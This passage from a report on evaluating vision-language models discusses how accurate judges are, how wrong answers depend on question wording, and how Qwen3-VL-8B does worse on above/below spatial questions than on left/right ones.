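| Judge that knows the original answer (VLTest) | Samples of up to 40 | 89% to 95% |

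None of these searches tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models probably make fewer errors on such questions, so a larger share of the failures reported by the same judge would be false discoveries.

### Failures that depend on the wording

A wrong answer may depend more on how the question is worded than on the image. Augustin and colleagues asked DASH's question in 11 wordings. On average, one LLaVA-NeXT model wrongly answered yes 82% of the time and PaliGemma 72%. PaliGemma's rate was only 31% for "Is … in the image?", which resembles a question from its training.

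Qi and Wang found a similar effect when they retested Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs it had failed. It answered 10% of them correctly when they slightly changed the instruction that came with each question, and 25% when they rephrased the questions themselves. Many of the original errors were close calls that a small change could reverse. A simple program trained on the text of other failed questions, without any images, could also answer 73% of the failed pairs correctly. The wording of the failed questions therefore had patterns that a description of the images alone would miss.

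The clearest systematic failure that Qi and Wang found concerns vertical position. On hand-labelled question pairs that they had not selected for failure, Qwen3-VL-8B got both questions right for 92% of left/right pairs but only 43% of above/below pairs. Yet on a separate set of carefully arranged photographs, it was correct on 96% of those showing one object below another. Ambiguous questions may explain part of the difference. In a street photograph, a distant car can be higher in the picture than a skateboard without being above it in the ordinary sense. Of the 372 pairs about spatial relations that Qi and Wang tried to label, 153 included a question that the labeller couldn't answer from the image.
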